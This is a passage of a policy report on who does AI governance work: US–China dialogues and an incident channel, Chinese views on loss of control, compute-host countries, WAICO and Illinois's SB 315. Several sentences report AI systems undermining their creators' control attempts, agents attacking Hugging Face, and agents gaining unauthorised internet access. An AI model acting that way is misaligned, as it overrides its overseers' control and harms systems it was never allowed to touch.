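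### What the governments have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the US presidency changed hands. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing the channel with generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. This is plausible, but a new administration might have dropped a better-staffed channel too.

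Beijing announced a new AI dialogue with Washington after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and Xinhua called the exchanges candid and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Both men also run their countries' trade negotiations. This gives the dialogue access to both presidents, which the Geneva talks lacked, but also ties it to arguments about tariffs and chips.

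After the summit later that month, the governments announced the incident channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether it did. UDN gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin still described it as due that month.

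Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a broader statement from Xi, who wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two sides promised the same thing until both sign a text in English and Chinese.

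The incident channel also needs a threshold for warnings. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese server but did no damage would trigger a warning under the first rule but not the second. Triolo adds that both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents before they could pass any on.

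He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Public statements don't identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would need staff outside ordinary office hours, because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter and a nine-to-five shift in Washington runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Beijing. Keeping one desk open at all hours on each side would take at least ten people in total.

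Some of the preparation could start without a political breakthrough. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal from the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, under which the United States and China would keep their own laws but share a list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for urgency. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet governments signed while expecting to remain adversaries. A small bilingual group could draft the AI version before either government asked for it.

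### Scientists, go-betweens and translators

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues between 2022 and May 2024. That count is more than two years old and predates the 2026 official dialogue, so it is a poor guide to the current number. It also doesn't show whether anyone with authority heard the participants' conclusions.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West. They met at Ditchley Park in England in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. The dialogues mainly produce consensus statements, including one on red lines that AI systems should not cross. According to 80,000 Hours, participants in Shanghai agreed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

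The Chinese signatories of the red-lines statements include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua. Yao also backed the creation of CnAISDA. Scientists like him can't negotiate for China, but officials may ask their advice. Asia Society considers these scientists the most likely source of working-level expertise for a government channel.

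A group at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, came closer to the regulator. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report with contributions from about 40 experts, which the conference released in November 2025. It proposed shared early warning and an emergency protocol under which countries could suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment. CAC officials almost certainly knew about the report, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

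Far more people read about these debates than take part in them, and most foreign readers depend on translators. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, publishes English translations of Chinese writing on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarises policy, research and expert opinion. The organisation also publishes a yearly report on the state of AI safety in China and runs a platform that monitors frontier models. It held a forum during the 2026 World AI Conference with speakers including Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Asia Society calls Concordia AI the most active Track 2 connector between the two countries' safety communities.

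### Does Beijing worry about losing control?

Graylin, who went to the Shanghai conference in July 2026, concludes that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support from Chinese officials. He thinks foreign specialists have a more promising first topic in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. His contacts close to the regulators described official "safety" as security and information control, and he found that AI companies mostly treated safety as complying with rules.

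CAICT had reached a compatible view in November 2025. An issue of AI Safety in China reports that the think tank ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it judged the risk extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It gave data leaks from chatbots medium priority because it judged them less severe but much more likely. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

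Other evidence points to growing concern. In 2025 the standards committee TC260 included loss of control in version 2.0 of its AI safety framework. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend development of particular high-risk AI technologies. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Concordia AI wants Chinese institutions to take these risks seriously, so it has a reason to notice good news. But its newsletter also reported CAICT's low ranking, which is some evidence that it doesn't leave out bad news.

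Much of this disagreement comes from describing different people at different times. Prominent Chinese scientists and lawyers clearly do worry about loss of control. The companies Graylin met in July mostly did not, and the regulator seems to have become more concerned since then, at least on paper. At the July conference, a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". None of this shows that Beijing would accept a costly restriction on its own companies to reduce the risk. As a small test, Asia Society suggests checking whether Zeng Yi appears in the Chinese delegation.

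CAICT already accepts that loss of control would be terrible but doubts that the danger is near. More arguments about human extinction would therefore add little, and test results and incident reports would be more relevant. One such incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, happened after CAICT made its ranking.

Misuse is an easier subject, though some kinds are easier to discuss than others. CAICT tested 15 Chinese open-source coding models and rated nine as medium risk and two as high. In one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. China and the United States therefore share a problem and have some data on it, but each also suspects the other of hacking. An American who describes her best test for AI-written attack code may help potential attackers. Chemical weapons may be less awkward to discuss. A Chinese government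 white paper of November 2025 called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

The two countries could also discuss testing before release. Bessent expects them to exchange good practice on it, according to a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Caixin contributor Gilad Abiri wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. But CAICT observes that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, so officials could discuss "safety tests" for some time before realizing they mean different things.

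### How many people could do the work?

The only available headcount is a rough guess. In an estimate it dates to 2021, 80,000 Hours supposed that fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance worldwide and that fewer than 10% of them, or fewer than 100 people, worked on coordination between China and the West. Applying 10% to the roughly 500 people in the 2025 count of non-technical work would give about 50, but nobody has checked whether that share was right in 2021 or is right now. Both figures would include people who write about China but never meet an official.

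Concordia AI's newsletter gives a small indication of how few people cover Chinese AI safety in English. Between late May and the end of October 2026, it published eight posts that name an author. Gabriel Wagner wrote or co-wrote all eight, five of them with Erik Lindblad. Colleagues no doubt helped, and other organisations also follow the subject, but much of what English-speaking readers learn from Concordia, the most active go-between on Chinese AI safety, comes through these two people.

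Asia Society reports that US officials, including those at CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. Graylin repeatedly heard in Shanghai that AI diplomacy has no Kissinger-like figure with standing in both countries. He thinks the first gap to fill is in the United States, which lacks the people and structure to carry out a technical arrangement and the political coalition to sustain one.

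The shortage outside China is worst among people who have the knowledge and can also work for a government. A government will usually want its own citizens with security clearances, and many of the best-connected people have spent years abroad or work for groups that value their independence. If governments could hire any specialist, even 100 would be plenty for the ten duty-desk posts.

China has plenty of AI researchers who speak its officials' language, but far fewer people who both study catastrophic risk and advise ministers. The same names keep recurring. Xue Lan, for example, is founding dean of the Tsinghua institute that the foreign ministry relies on, chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and supported the creation of CnAISDA. On some subjects there may be hardly anyone, as participants in the Berkeley verification workshop concluded about verification in mainland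 China.

Foreign recruits can't do much about this. 80,000 Hours notes that citizenship matters most in jobs close to the Chinese government, including governance research at universities and think tanks. A visa that China introduced in October 2025 makes it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work there, but it won't get them jobs in a ministry. Chinese institutions would have to create most of the jobs, and there are some signs that they are doing so. For example, Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had a new safety department.

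### The risks of doing it

Experience abroad and foreign contacts help people do this work, but can also disqualify them from it. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that a long stay in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, could make a US security clearance harder to get. Yet China is among the preferred destinations for the Boren Awards, which fund language study abroad for Americans headed for federal jobs. Chinese applicants who have studied abroad for more than six months may be ruled out of some public posts, such as those in the police. Britain vets Chinese students who want to do postgraduate work in AI.

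Working through think tanks is also risky, because their researchers can lose access to China over disputes they had no part in. In March 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, after the EU had sanctioned Chinese officials. People on the sanctions list could no longer travel to China or do business there.

The more serious worry is that the work will strengthen a rival. Chinese researchers reasonably argue that they can't assess a model without access to it. To Washington, the same request can look like an attempt to obtain American technology. Graylin's Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be removed from US sanctions and export-control lists, so a well-meaning go-between can easily end up passing on lobbying requests. Graylin accepts that Beijing gives up little by making its offers, but he would judge each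 arrangement by whether it improves on the current situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other.

By that standard, a common form for reporting incidents is a good place to start, because it would show each side what the other considers dangerous without revealing how to build anything. A detailed method for drawing out a model's hacking abilities is much riskier to share. Someone has to judge the many cases in between, which requires understanding both the method and the people receiving it. 80,000 Hours advises people in this field to build a good network and avoid acting alone, even when they feel sure. That is sensible, but in a field this small there may be only a handful of people to ask.

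## Who works on catastrophic risk in the Gulf, India and other compute hosts?

American and Chinese companies develop most frontier models, but some of the computers they use are in other countries. Graylin and colleagues report from Shanghai that Chinese laboratories still do much of their frontier training on advanced Nvidia chips that they access through offshore partners. American companies are also building data centres abroad. In an emergency, the officials who can physically reach the machines may therefore work for the compute host, the country where the data centre is.

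### What a host controls

A government has the usual powers over a building on its land, as long as its own laws let officials use them.

| Power | What a host can do | Where the power runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Refuse a new data centre or attach conditions to it | The licence doesn't reveal what later customers run |
| Electricity | Limit or cut the supply | The grid can't single out one customer's work |
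| Inspection | Send officials in to count the chips | They can't test a foreign model without the developer's help |
| Export conditions | Require a permit before chips leave the country | Washington sets the terms on which American chips arrive |
| Shutdown order | Make the local operator stop a customer | The order doesn't reach copies abroad |

In a hypothetical case, a local company owns a 100 MW data centre and an American company operates the chips. A developer from a third country rents 3,200 of them for a training run that draws 4.5 MW. The host country's digital ministry hears that the run has become dangerous and tells the grid operator to cut the power. The backup generators start, so the run continues. If officials then enter the building and stop the generators, they also stop the other 95.5 MW of work, which may include storing a hospital's records.

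An order to the operator would be much better, because the operator knows which chips the developer is using. But its staff may want to ask their head office in America first, and the model could be copied elsewhere in the meantime. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a secret model of the same size would take about 37 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

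The host's bargaining power also changes over time. Before construction, the company can take its money to another country. Once the chips are installed, the host has physical control of them, but they wear out and become obsolete. If a site normally replaces a fifth of its chips each year and the US government stops the supply, the host will have only 40% of them left after three years.

The United States has often changed its terms for exporting chips. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a report from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes a January 2025 rule that would have divided the world into three tiers, with limited quotas of chips for about 150 countries in the middle tier. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, and has since granted licences case by case, using access to chips as a tool of diplomacy and trade. A host that promises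 to monitor its customers may therefore get no better access to chips if its government and the US are arguing about something else.

### The Gulf

In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. At 1.4 kW per chip, a gigawatt supports about 714,000 chips, more than twice the 320,000 needed for a 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP. If the partners finish the cluster, it could host a run that even the most permissive of the treaty proposals would ban. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It said in 2025 that it aimed to have 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030. These announced plans are weak evidence of how much capacity is running today.

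Ownership gives both governments an informal power that most regulators lack, since a minister can telephone the chief executive. But it also gives the minister a reason to keep the site running, because the state loses money when it stops.

A host can also give up its powers. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let some data centres in the kingdom operate under a foreign country's law. This would reassure foreign customers who worry about Saudi officials reading their data. It could also leave Saudi inspectors with no right to enter, depending on the final law and the agreements with each foreign government.

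The UAE has had a minister for artificial intelligence since 2017, and Saudi Arabia has a Data and AI Authority. Both have a broad remit to develop and promote AI, so their staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people work on catastrophic risk. The clearest sign of such work comes from developers. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which a developer sets thresholds for intolerable risk and explains what it would do if a model reached them. Each developer needs someone to write and apply that policy, but two or three people could do this, and they would answer to the developer.

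The political terms on which the Gulf gets its chips may matter more than any safety policy. The United States relaxed its AI chip restrictions for the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

### India and its summit

India's government has a different kind of leverage because it pays for some of the computing. In late 2025 it said its IndiaAI Mission offered about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices. At 1.4 kW each, they would draw about 53 MW, a twentieth of the power of the planned Abu Dhabi cluster. Private companies supply the chips, but the government could make safety testing a condition of the subsidy without passing a law. It has no such leverage over a foreign company that builds its own site.

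India's electronics and IT ministry leads on AI. In January 2025 it announced an AI Safety Institute that would work through universities and other partners rather than a single laboratory. Takshashila Institution reported that India was still setting up the institute and a separate AI Governance Group in 2025, and that it preferred self-regulation and voluntary disclosure. It is hard to count the people working in a network like this, because a professor who runs one project for the institute may be listed on its website but work for it only one day a week.

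India has relevant expertise. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras represented the country on the expert panel for the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and chaired the committee that drafted the government's AI governance guidelines. Indian think tanks also work on AI governance, though much of their recent work concerns India's position between two powers. For example, Manoj P V of the Centre for Public Policy Research has written about how India's decision to stay out of China's new AI organisation affects its strategic position.

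In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began with the safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It had three guiding principles (people, planet and progress), and Carnegie India's *For People, Planet, and Progress* assesses the results of its seven working themes. In a companion article, Singh (2026) credits the summit with establishing wide access and development as legitimate aims for international cooperation, rather than concerns to take up after safety. This change in priorities gives no government a new duty to test a dangerous model or report an accident.

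Safety was still on the agenda in Delhi, as Devex's *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit* reports, but American officials came to discuss other things. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, told the summit that Washington wanted the world to use American AI technology, from the chips upwards. India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on critical minerals, semiconductors and supply chains. Ratna, in *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, presents the agreement as half of a new American plan for emerging economies. Its stated purpose is to secure supply, but it could affect catastrophic risk indirectly if its members later agreed on who may buy advanced chips.

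### Malaysia

Malaysia has already used one of the powers in the table. In July 2025 its trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips, after Washington became concerned that such chips were reaching China. The ministry relied on an existing strategic trade law, which shows that a host can act quickly without passing a new one. The rule covers only chips that leave the country, so a foreign developer that rents them inside a Malaysian data centre needs no export permit.

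Malaysia's National AI Office, launched in December 2024, coordinates AI policy. The office and the trade ministry would have a role in an emergency, and the energy regulator probably would too. Unlike India and the two Gulf states, Malaysia has joined the organisation that China set up in 2026.

### What the new organisation asks of its members

Twenty-nine countries, including Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no G7 or EU country signed. India sent a delegation to the conference that followed but did not join WAICO, making it the only founding BRICS member outside the organisation, according to India's World's *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*. Oman was the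 only Gulf Arab monarchy among the first 37 members.

Membership mainly commits a country to taking part. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes a Council that makes decisions, a Secretariat that carries them out, and three priorities: training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN. The agreement also mentions mitigating risks and promoting safe AI. But none of the three priorities limits training runs or sets up inspections of data centres, and the organisation's respect for national sovereignty would make either difficult to impose.

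Even these commitments were slow to become binding. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, as La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports, and 38 countries have now signed. According to the Russian news site Klerk.ru, the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026.

China has made the most definite promise. At the conference, Xi announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. If, for illustration, one place in a hundred went to someone studying catastrophic risk, the programme would train ten such people a year for the whole developing world, which would still be useful in a field this small.

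WAICO's work on risk will depend on what its members ask for. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, and an Iranian official said some members liked the idea. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* also reports that Iran wanted fair and affordable access to computing power and called for the world to take military AI far more seriously. A country can therefore care a great deal about one catastrophic risk while showing little interest in the risk of humans losing control of AI models.

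Researchers disagree about where WAICO is heading. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a European think tank on Asia, suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating it as a body for setting norms. Graylin thinks Beijing intends to compete with the UN for influence, but that most of what WAICO offers would complement the UN's plans. He recommends that other countries seek observer status and help with WAICO's standards for evaluating models. The founding agreement allows this, and taking part would let safety specialists meet Malaysian and Brazilian officials without asking either government to leave WAICO.

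### Is catastrophic risk a foreign priority?

Sharma and Munga (2026) find in *South-South AI Collaboration* that developing-country governments from Nairobi to Jakarta increasingly see AI as a practical tool for development and better public services rather than as an abstract frontier technology. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building capacity.

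There is a fair argument that governments with few AI experts should put other work first. If a ministry has ten people who understand AI and one spends the year on loss of control, it has a tenth fewer for work such as the crop-disease service or the hospital system, which has to wait. The companies that create the danger are mostly in the United States and China, so those two governments could be expected to pay for preventing it. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities, according to India's World.

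Money is the weaker part of this argument, at least in India. According to the same magazine, the government allocated ₹20 billion to AI for the year ending in March 2026 and spent ₹3.79 billion, about 19%. A team of ten at ₹5 million each would cost ₹50 million, or 0.3% of the unspent money. Skilled officials are scarcer than money, and the underspending may be a sign of that.

The conflict over access is harder to resolve. Indian companies save money by running Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Industry executives say these models can cut deployment costs by a factor of ten. If an international agreement banned releasing the weights of any model that could help someone build a biological weapon, India would lose a cheap model because of what someone else might do with it. A larger safety institute in Delhi could check whether the danger was real, but it wouldn't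 prevent this loss. Negotiators might offer supervised access to the same model at a similar price.

Not everyone who speaks for the global south wants AI to arrive faster. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, told Devex in Delhi that she did not see why AI couldn't slow down. Governments that want access to AI probably don't speak for every researcher or citizen.

### How much influence do hosts have?

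A compute host that depends on one supplier will find it hard to impose rules that the supplier dislikes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi worries that foreign access "can be shut down overnight", whether the supplier is American or Chinese. Washington also pressures governments directly. Sajid (2026), in *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry*, describes reports that Washington planned to warn signatories of its "AI Opportunity Statement" against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements.

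Others fear that hosts will have the weakest rules, since governments competing for data centres have a reason to regulate lightly. India's mix of self-regulation and data-centre incentives fits this worry. But the Takshashila Institution's comparison also shows that the US dropped federal requirements to disclose large training runs, and the institution concludes that every major power put innovation ahead of accountability in 2025. A developer wanting to avoid federal rules on training would therefore have had little reason to leave the US that year.

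The hopeful view is that hosts could check the two leading powers by acting together. If only Malaysia required advance notice of very large training runs, a developer could go to Abu Dhabi instead, but it would have far fewer places to go if the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India required the same. These four countries don't belong to one bloc, which makes an agreement harder to reach but also harder for either power to dismiss as the other's project.

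Host countries have the most influence over what happens on their own soil in an emergency and the least over which models companies build. A government that only wants to be ready for such an emergency would need a round-the-clock duty desk and a couple of specialists, or about seven people per country and 28 across these four.

The evidence that hosts fall short of this standard is weaker than the evidence for verification. India is the closest to a clear shortfall, because its institute was still taking shape in 2025. In the Gulf and Malaysia, people who handle chip permits or critical infrastructure may already be able to do part of the job under another title. A funder could learn more by checking whether each government can be reached at night than by reading its AI strategy.

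## Who drafts AI laws outside Washington and Brussels?

A host government can order a shutdown only if a law gives some office that power, and someone has to draft that law. Drafting capacity is the ability to turn an aim, such as making AI companies prepare for catastrophes, into definitions, thresholds, duties, enforcement powers and penalties. The text then has to survive legislators' attempts to amend it and possible court challenges from companies.

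The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gave the property damage figure as $1 million. If that were right, an AI agent's cyberattack that destroyed $2 million of factory equipment would count as a catastrophe. The act also excludes falls in share value from property damage. Otherwise, a minor incident at a large public company could pass the $1 billion threshold just by lowering its share price.

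### The people who write a bill

A legislator sponsors the bill and decides which compromises to accept, while aides do much of the negotiating. Legislative counsel, the legislature's own lawyers, turn instructions into statutory language. In Illinois they work at the Legislative Reference Bureau, whose file number appears on every page of SB 315. Committee staff analyse the bill and organise hearings. Outside groups and companies offer drafts, witnesses and amendments.

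The help available to a bill's sponsor varies widely between states. The National Conference of State Legislatures has estimated that full-time legislatures average about 1,250 staff and part-time ones about 160. California, New York and Illinois have full-time legislatures. Utah's is part-time, and its regular session lasts 45 days.

The same staff also handle schools, prisons and roads. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That is about 23 bills per state, and most probably had little to do with catastrophic risk.

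### How Illinois wrote SB 315

SB 315 was originally a bill about predatory loans (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It had been dormant for more than a year when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May 2026 that replaced the whole text with the AI act. Reviving an old bill saves time because it has already completed some of the required stages. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after the amendment (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

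A lot of work preceded those 16 days. Edly-Allen had filed two related bills in February. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) had the same title as the eventual act and required published safety frameworks and incident reports to the state's emergency agency. It would also have created a public computing resource called ILCompute. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) included third-party audits and plans for protecting children who use chatbots. In effect, SB 315 combined the frameworks and reporting from SB3312 with the audits from SB3261, and left out ILCompute and the child-protection plans.

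OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers who had published safety reports from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a description of the bill as more extreme than those OpenAI had supported before. Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026).

Both companies hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, and took part in private discussions alongside two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills. *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Edly-Allen said she switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations, but it does not identify who drew the red lines. Both companies endorsed SB 315, although it contains neither of their first choices, the liability shield and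 the child-protection plans.

*Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that further amendments followed requests from the state emergency agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. The Republican leader, John Curran, had complained in committee on 13 May that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. The text the Senate passed eight days later requires auditors to show competence and have experience working with technical experts on frontier model safety. It also bars auditors and the companies they audit from having a financial interest in each other. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

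Edly-Allen filed the last amendment on the day of the Senate vote, and the House made no changes, so its members had six days with the final text. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, did consult the chamber's legal staff, and a working group of legislators looked into whether anyone could carry out the audits. Didech concluded that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

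### Who will enforce it

Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, only the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish, report or arrange an audit. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit requirement starts at $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit.

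The state's emergency agency receives the incident reports, produces an annual report starting in 2029, and charges large developers for the cost of running the system. If it hired five specialists at $200,000 a year each and ten companies qualified as large developers, each company would pay $100,000 a year, so the positions should be easy to fund. Finding five people who can read a frontier company's incident report critically may be much harder, and the act sets no minimum number of specialists.

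Companies must register from January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, a long wait at the current pace of AI progress. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no comparable annual audit requirement in California's or New York's law, although NPR Illinois reports that New York requires one audit when a developer first reaches a certain size.

The Illinois auditor's main task is to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, told NPR Illinois that a company could follow its framework and still release something risky. For example, a framework might treat a model as dangerous only if it could design a pandemic virus with no human help. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the company had applied this threshold, even though it is far too high.

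TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that without national standards, auditors would make subjective judgements. This is partly a complaint that industry makes about any audit, but someone does still have to write the standard that AI safety auditors apply, and that requires different skills from writing the statute.

### How the wording travels

Illinois drew most of its act from other states' legislation. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identifies California's SB 53 as a model, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) adds New York's RAISE Act. Utah's HB 286 is similar.

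| Bill | Outcome | Deadline for reporting most incidents | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since September 2025 | 15 days | The basic structure |
| New York RAISE Act | Law since December 2025 | 72 hours | A shorter deadline |
| Utah HB 286 | Died in the state Senate in 2026 | 15 days | Child-protection plans for chatbots |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | 72 hours | Annual independent audits |

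All four apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same compute threshold, and the FRONTIER Act now before Congress adopts it from the states.

A shared text benefits companies because they can comply once. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match all three state laws. Shared text also benefits small legislatures, which get expert drafting for free.

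Legislatures that copy each other's laws can also copy their mistakes. A dangerous model trained efficiently with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside all three laws, and each legislature would have to amend its own. The threshold may also become too broad, since Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, told the Illinois Senate that small companies adapting open models could fall within the definition. He has a point, because the act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning. On one reading, a startup that spends 10^22 operations adapting a model that took 2 × 10^26 has made a frontier model. Another sentence in the act would have settled the question, which a court may now have to decide. Kudon also warned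 startups about the cost of audits, but the revenue threshold exempts them from that requirement. They might still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents.

Two California bills from 2025 address who may work as an AI auditor, a question Illinois left mostly open. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. SB 813, which Fathom promoted, would have the state recognise private bodies that certify AI models, and an early version offered certified developers some protection in lawsuits. SB 315 uses neither system. Legislators have copied the definitions of frontier models much more readily than the rules for supervising auditors.

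### National parliaments

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed in December 2024 and which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The assembly left the threshold, the most technical part of the drafting, to a presidential decree, and government officials set it at 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of what a first violation could cost in Illinois.

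In 2022, Brazil's Senate asked a commission of 18 jurists to draft an AI law. Few American states could assemble a commission like that for one bill. But the jurists' draft concentrated on discrimination and the rights of people affected by AI decisions rather than on loss of control. The Senate passed a version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

In Britain, specialist lawyers in the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel draft government bills, and the AI Security Institute could advise on the technical parts. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. It had people who could write such a bill, but it had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

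### Capacity or dependence?

In Illinois, Scott Wisor helped shape the bill, testified for it, and explained the act's limits to reporters when the governor signed it. His organisation, the Secure AI Project, requested amendments. It was also one of three groups that Senator Scott Wiener named as sponsors of California's SB 53. It is impressive that one nonprofit worked on two of the three state laws, and slightly worrying that there was not more competition.

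Most state legislatures meet in the first months of the year, so bills in different states need attention at the same time. If each bill needs one independent expert in the capitol for its last two weeks, a group with three experts can cover three bills at once. Ten simultaneous bills would need ten experts, even if each had only a few weeks' work.

The companies can fill the gap, but they have an interest in the result. Anthropic, for example, requested amendments to an act that regulates it. Such requests can be useful because a developer knows which records it keeps and which duties would be unworkable. But legislators still need someone else who can tell whether a clause is unworkable or just inconvenient for the developer.

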